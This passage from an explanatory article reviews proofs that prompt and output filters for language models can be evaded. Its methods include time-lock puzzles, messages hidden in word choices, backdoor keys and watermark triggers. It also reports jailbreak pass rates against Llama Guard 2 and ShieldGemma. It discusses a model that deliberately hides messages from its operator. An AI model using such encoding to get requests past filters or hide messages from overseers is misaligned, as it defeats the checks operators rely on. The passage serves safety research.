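which means squaring *r* over and over, *t* times, and keeping only the remainder after division by *n*. Take *n* = 55, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. The solver gets 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and finally 16. The creator knows that 55 = 5 × 11 and can use a shortcut. She computes (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40, finds that 2¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 24 when divided by 40, and needs only 2²⁴ mod 55, which is also 16. If *t* were a trillion, her exponent would still be less than 40, whereas the solver would face a trillion squarings.

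The numbers in this small example soon repeat, which would let the solver take a shortcut, but real puzzles use a far larger *n*. Extra processors don't help, because each squaring starts from the result of the last. Nobody has proved that there is no faster method, so the puzzle's security is an assumption, though cryptographers have relied on it for decades.

Ball and colleagues hide the puzzle in ordinary prose. A language model picks each word partly at random, so its choices can encode bits. Where "big" and "large" are equally likely, for example, "big" could stand for 0 and "large" for 1. A text with 200 such choices can carry 200 hidden bits. If the bits look random, the text looks like any other text from that model. The full method also works when the words are not equally likely.

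They prove one theorem for prompt filters and another for output filters, and the two rest on different conditions.

| | Prompt filter | Output filter |
|---|---|---|
| What the filter reads | The prompt | The prompt and the reply |
| Time available to the filter | Much less than the model has | Possibly more than the model has, but much less than it takes to find out whether the reply is harmful |
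| Where the puzzle is | In the prompt, for the model to solve | In the reply, for the recipient to solve |
| What the proof constructs | A model that looks for puzzles and obeys what they contain | A model that writes puzzles, and a measure of harm that counts what they contain |
| Result | The filter can't tell harmful prompts from innocent ones | The filter can't tell harmful replies from replies to an innocent prompt |

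Both theorems assume that time-lock puzzles are secure and that innocent text is varied enough to hide one.

### The theorem for prompt filters

A harmful prompt hides a puzzle and a request encrypted with the puzzle's solution. The model recovers both, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this prompt from innocent ones, so it must block both or neither. Most filters use less computation than the model, because a filter as large as the model would make every reply slower and more expensive.

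In the proof, "much less" time means fewer than about *t*^ε steps, where *t* is the number of steps the puzzle takes and ε is some number below 1 that the proof doesn't specify. For a puzzle that takes a trillion steps, the theorem would cover filters that take under a million steps if ε is 0.5, or under about 63 billion, a sixteenth of the puzzle's length, if ε is 0.9. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a filter with half the model's computing time must fail.

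A larger gap between the theorem and real services is the kind of model the theorem assumes. That model searches every prompt for puzzles but behaves normally on nearly all innocent prompts, so testing wouldn't reveal the problem. Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces such a model. An ordinary model would need instructions for decoding the message, and a filter could look for those. The hidden message in the formal version is also very short, and works more like the number of an item on a list of harmful requests that the model already has.

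Ball and colleagues accept that their model is contrived, but argue that an outside regulator who can't inspect a model needs a filter that works for every possible model. They also point out that a flaw in Ethereum's smart contracts (programs that manage digital money) once looked like a theoretical curiosity, until a thief used it to steal over $60 million in 2016. These are fair reasons for a regulator to ask for access to a model's internals, but they matter less to a company that trained the model and wants to filter its own service.

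Two variants replace the puzzle with a key that somebody must already have put inside the model. In one, the attacker shares a secret key with the model. In the other, anyone can use the model's public key to hide a request that only the model can read. These results hold even if the filter has far more computing power than the model, provided that the filter can't break standard encryption.

Another theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them. If a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in a text) can survive the filter's edits, an attacker who shares the watermark's key with the model can use it to trigger harmful behaviour. The theorem does not cover filters that rewrite prompts thoroughly enough to remove the watermark.

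### The theorem for output filters

Here the filter may be more powerful than the model, because the model doesn't have to solve the puzzle. It already has the primes, so it can create the puzzle with little computation and hide it in a harmless-looking reply. Anyone trying to find out what the reply contains has to solve the puzzle, which is hard.

In the main version, opening the puzzle takes so long that no real recipient could do it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, note that an easier puzzle also works, but the theorem then covers only filters with much less time than the recipient. For example, a filter on a chat service might have two seconds, while a recipient can run a computer for a month, over a million times as long. The company can't make up the difference by buying more processors, because the squarings must be done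 one after another.

The theorem still applies only to a model that deliberately hides messages from its operator. Ball and colleagues motivate it with a more ordinary case, a business plan that cuts costs by quietly steering certain customers away. The proof doesn't cover this case because the plan contains no puzzle, though its effects may well be hard to foresee.

The paper also reports a small experiment with 1,097 jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of them in plain form and between 66% and 88% in coded form, depending on the code. A second filter, ShieldGemma, let through 79% in plain form and between 78% and 92% in coded form. The experiment doesn't test the theorem, because the conversation given to the filters also included the decoded text. The filters missed requests that were already decoded in their input, so a lack of computing time can't be the reason.

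### What it costs to escape the proofs

All these results concern the worst case, showing that some harmful text can get past a certain kind of filter, but not how often this happens or how hard such text is to find. *Position* acknowledges that requiring a guarantee against every possible attack may be too demanding, and that AI safety researchers haven't made clear whether they want one. A company that wants to close the gaps can change the conditions under which the filter works.

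| Change to the filter | Main cost | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole conversation | More computing for each reply | Composition across conversations, encryption with a key the filter can't find, Ball and colleagues' output theorem |
| Match the model's computing power | About twice the computing, and longer delays | The same, plus the results for models with a built-in key |
| Block whatever it can't read | Harmless code and data | Composition, and messages hidden in ordinary prose |
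| Examine the model's internal state | Needs the model owner's cooperation | Composition |

A filter that reads the whole conversation, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does, has access to any key that the user wrote in the prompt. Composition is harder to stop. The company would have to store and compare all of a user's conversations, which would seriously reduce the user's privacy, and it would still miss what the user asked elsewhere.

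A filter with as much computing power as the model could solve a puzzle in a prompt if it knew how the model finds the puzzle. The 2025 paper asks why anyone would then keep the untrusted model, since the filter could do the model's work. One possible answer is that judging a text is a narrower job than answering any question, so a model that only judges may be easier to train and test.

Ball and colleagues prove that filters much weaker than the model can't guarantee safety. They also conclude that companies must spend at least as much on safety as on capability, but their theorems don't establish this, nor do they show that equal spending would guarantee safety.

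A filter that blocks unreadable text stops ordinary ciphers without having to break them. It also blocks an encryption key, a Base64 image or a test file that a programmer has asked for. A message hidden in normal prose would still get through, but at one hidden bit per word, 1,000 characters would take a reply of about 8,000 words, and the model must be able to write such a reply.

Both groups' impossibility proofs treat the model as a closed box, so they don't cover methods that read its activations, such as Anthropic's probe. Glukhov and colleagues left such methods out because they saw no way to guarantee that such a detector would be reliable, but neither group proves that it would fail.
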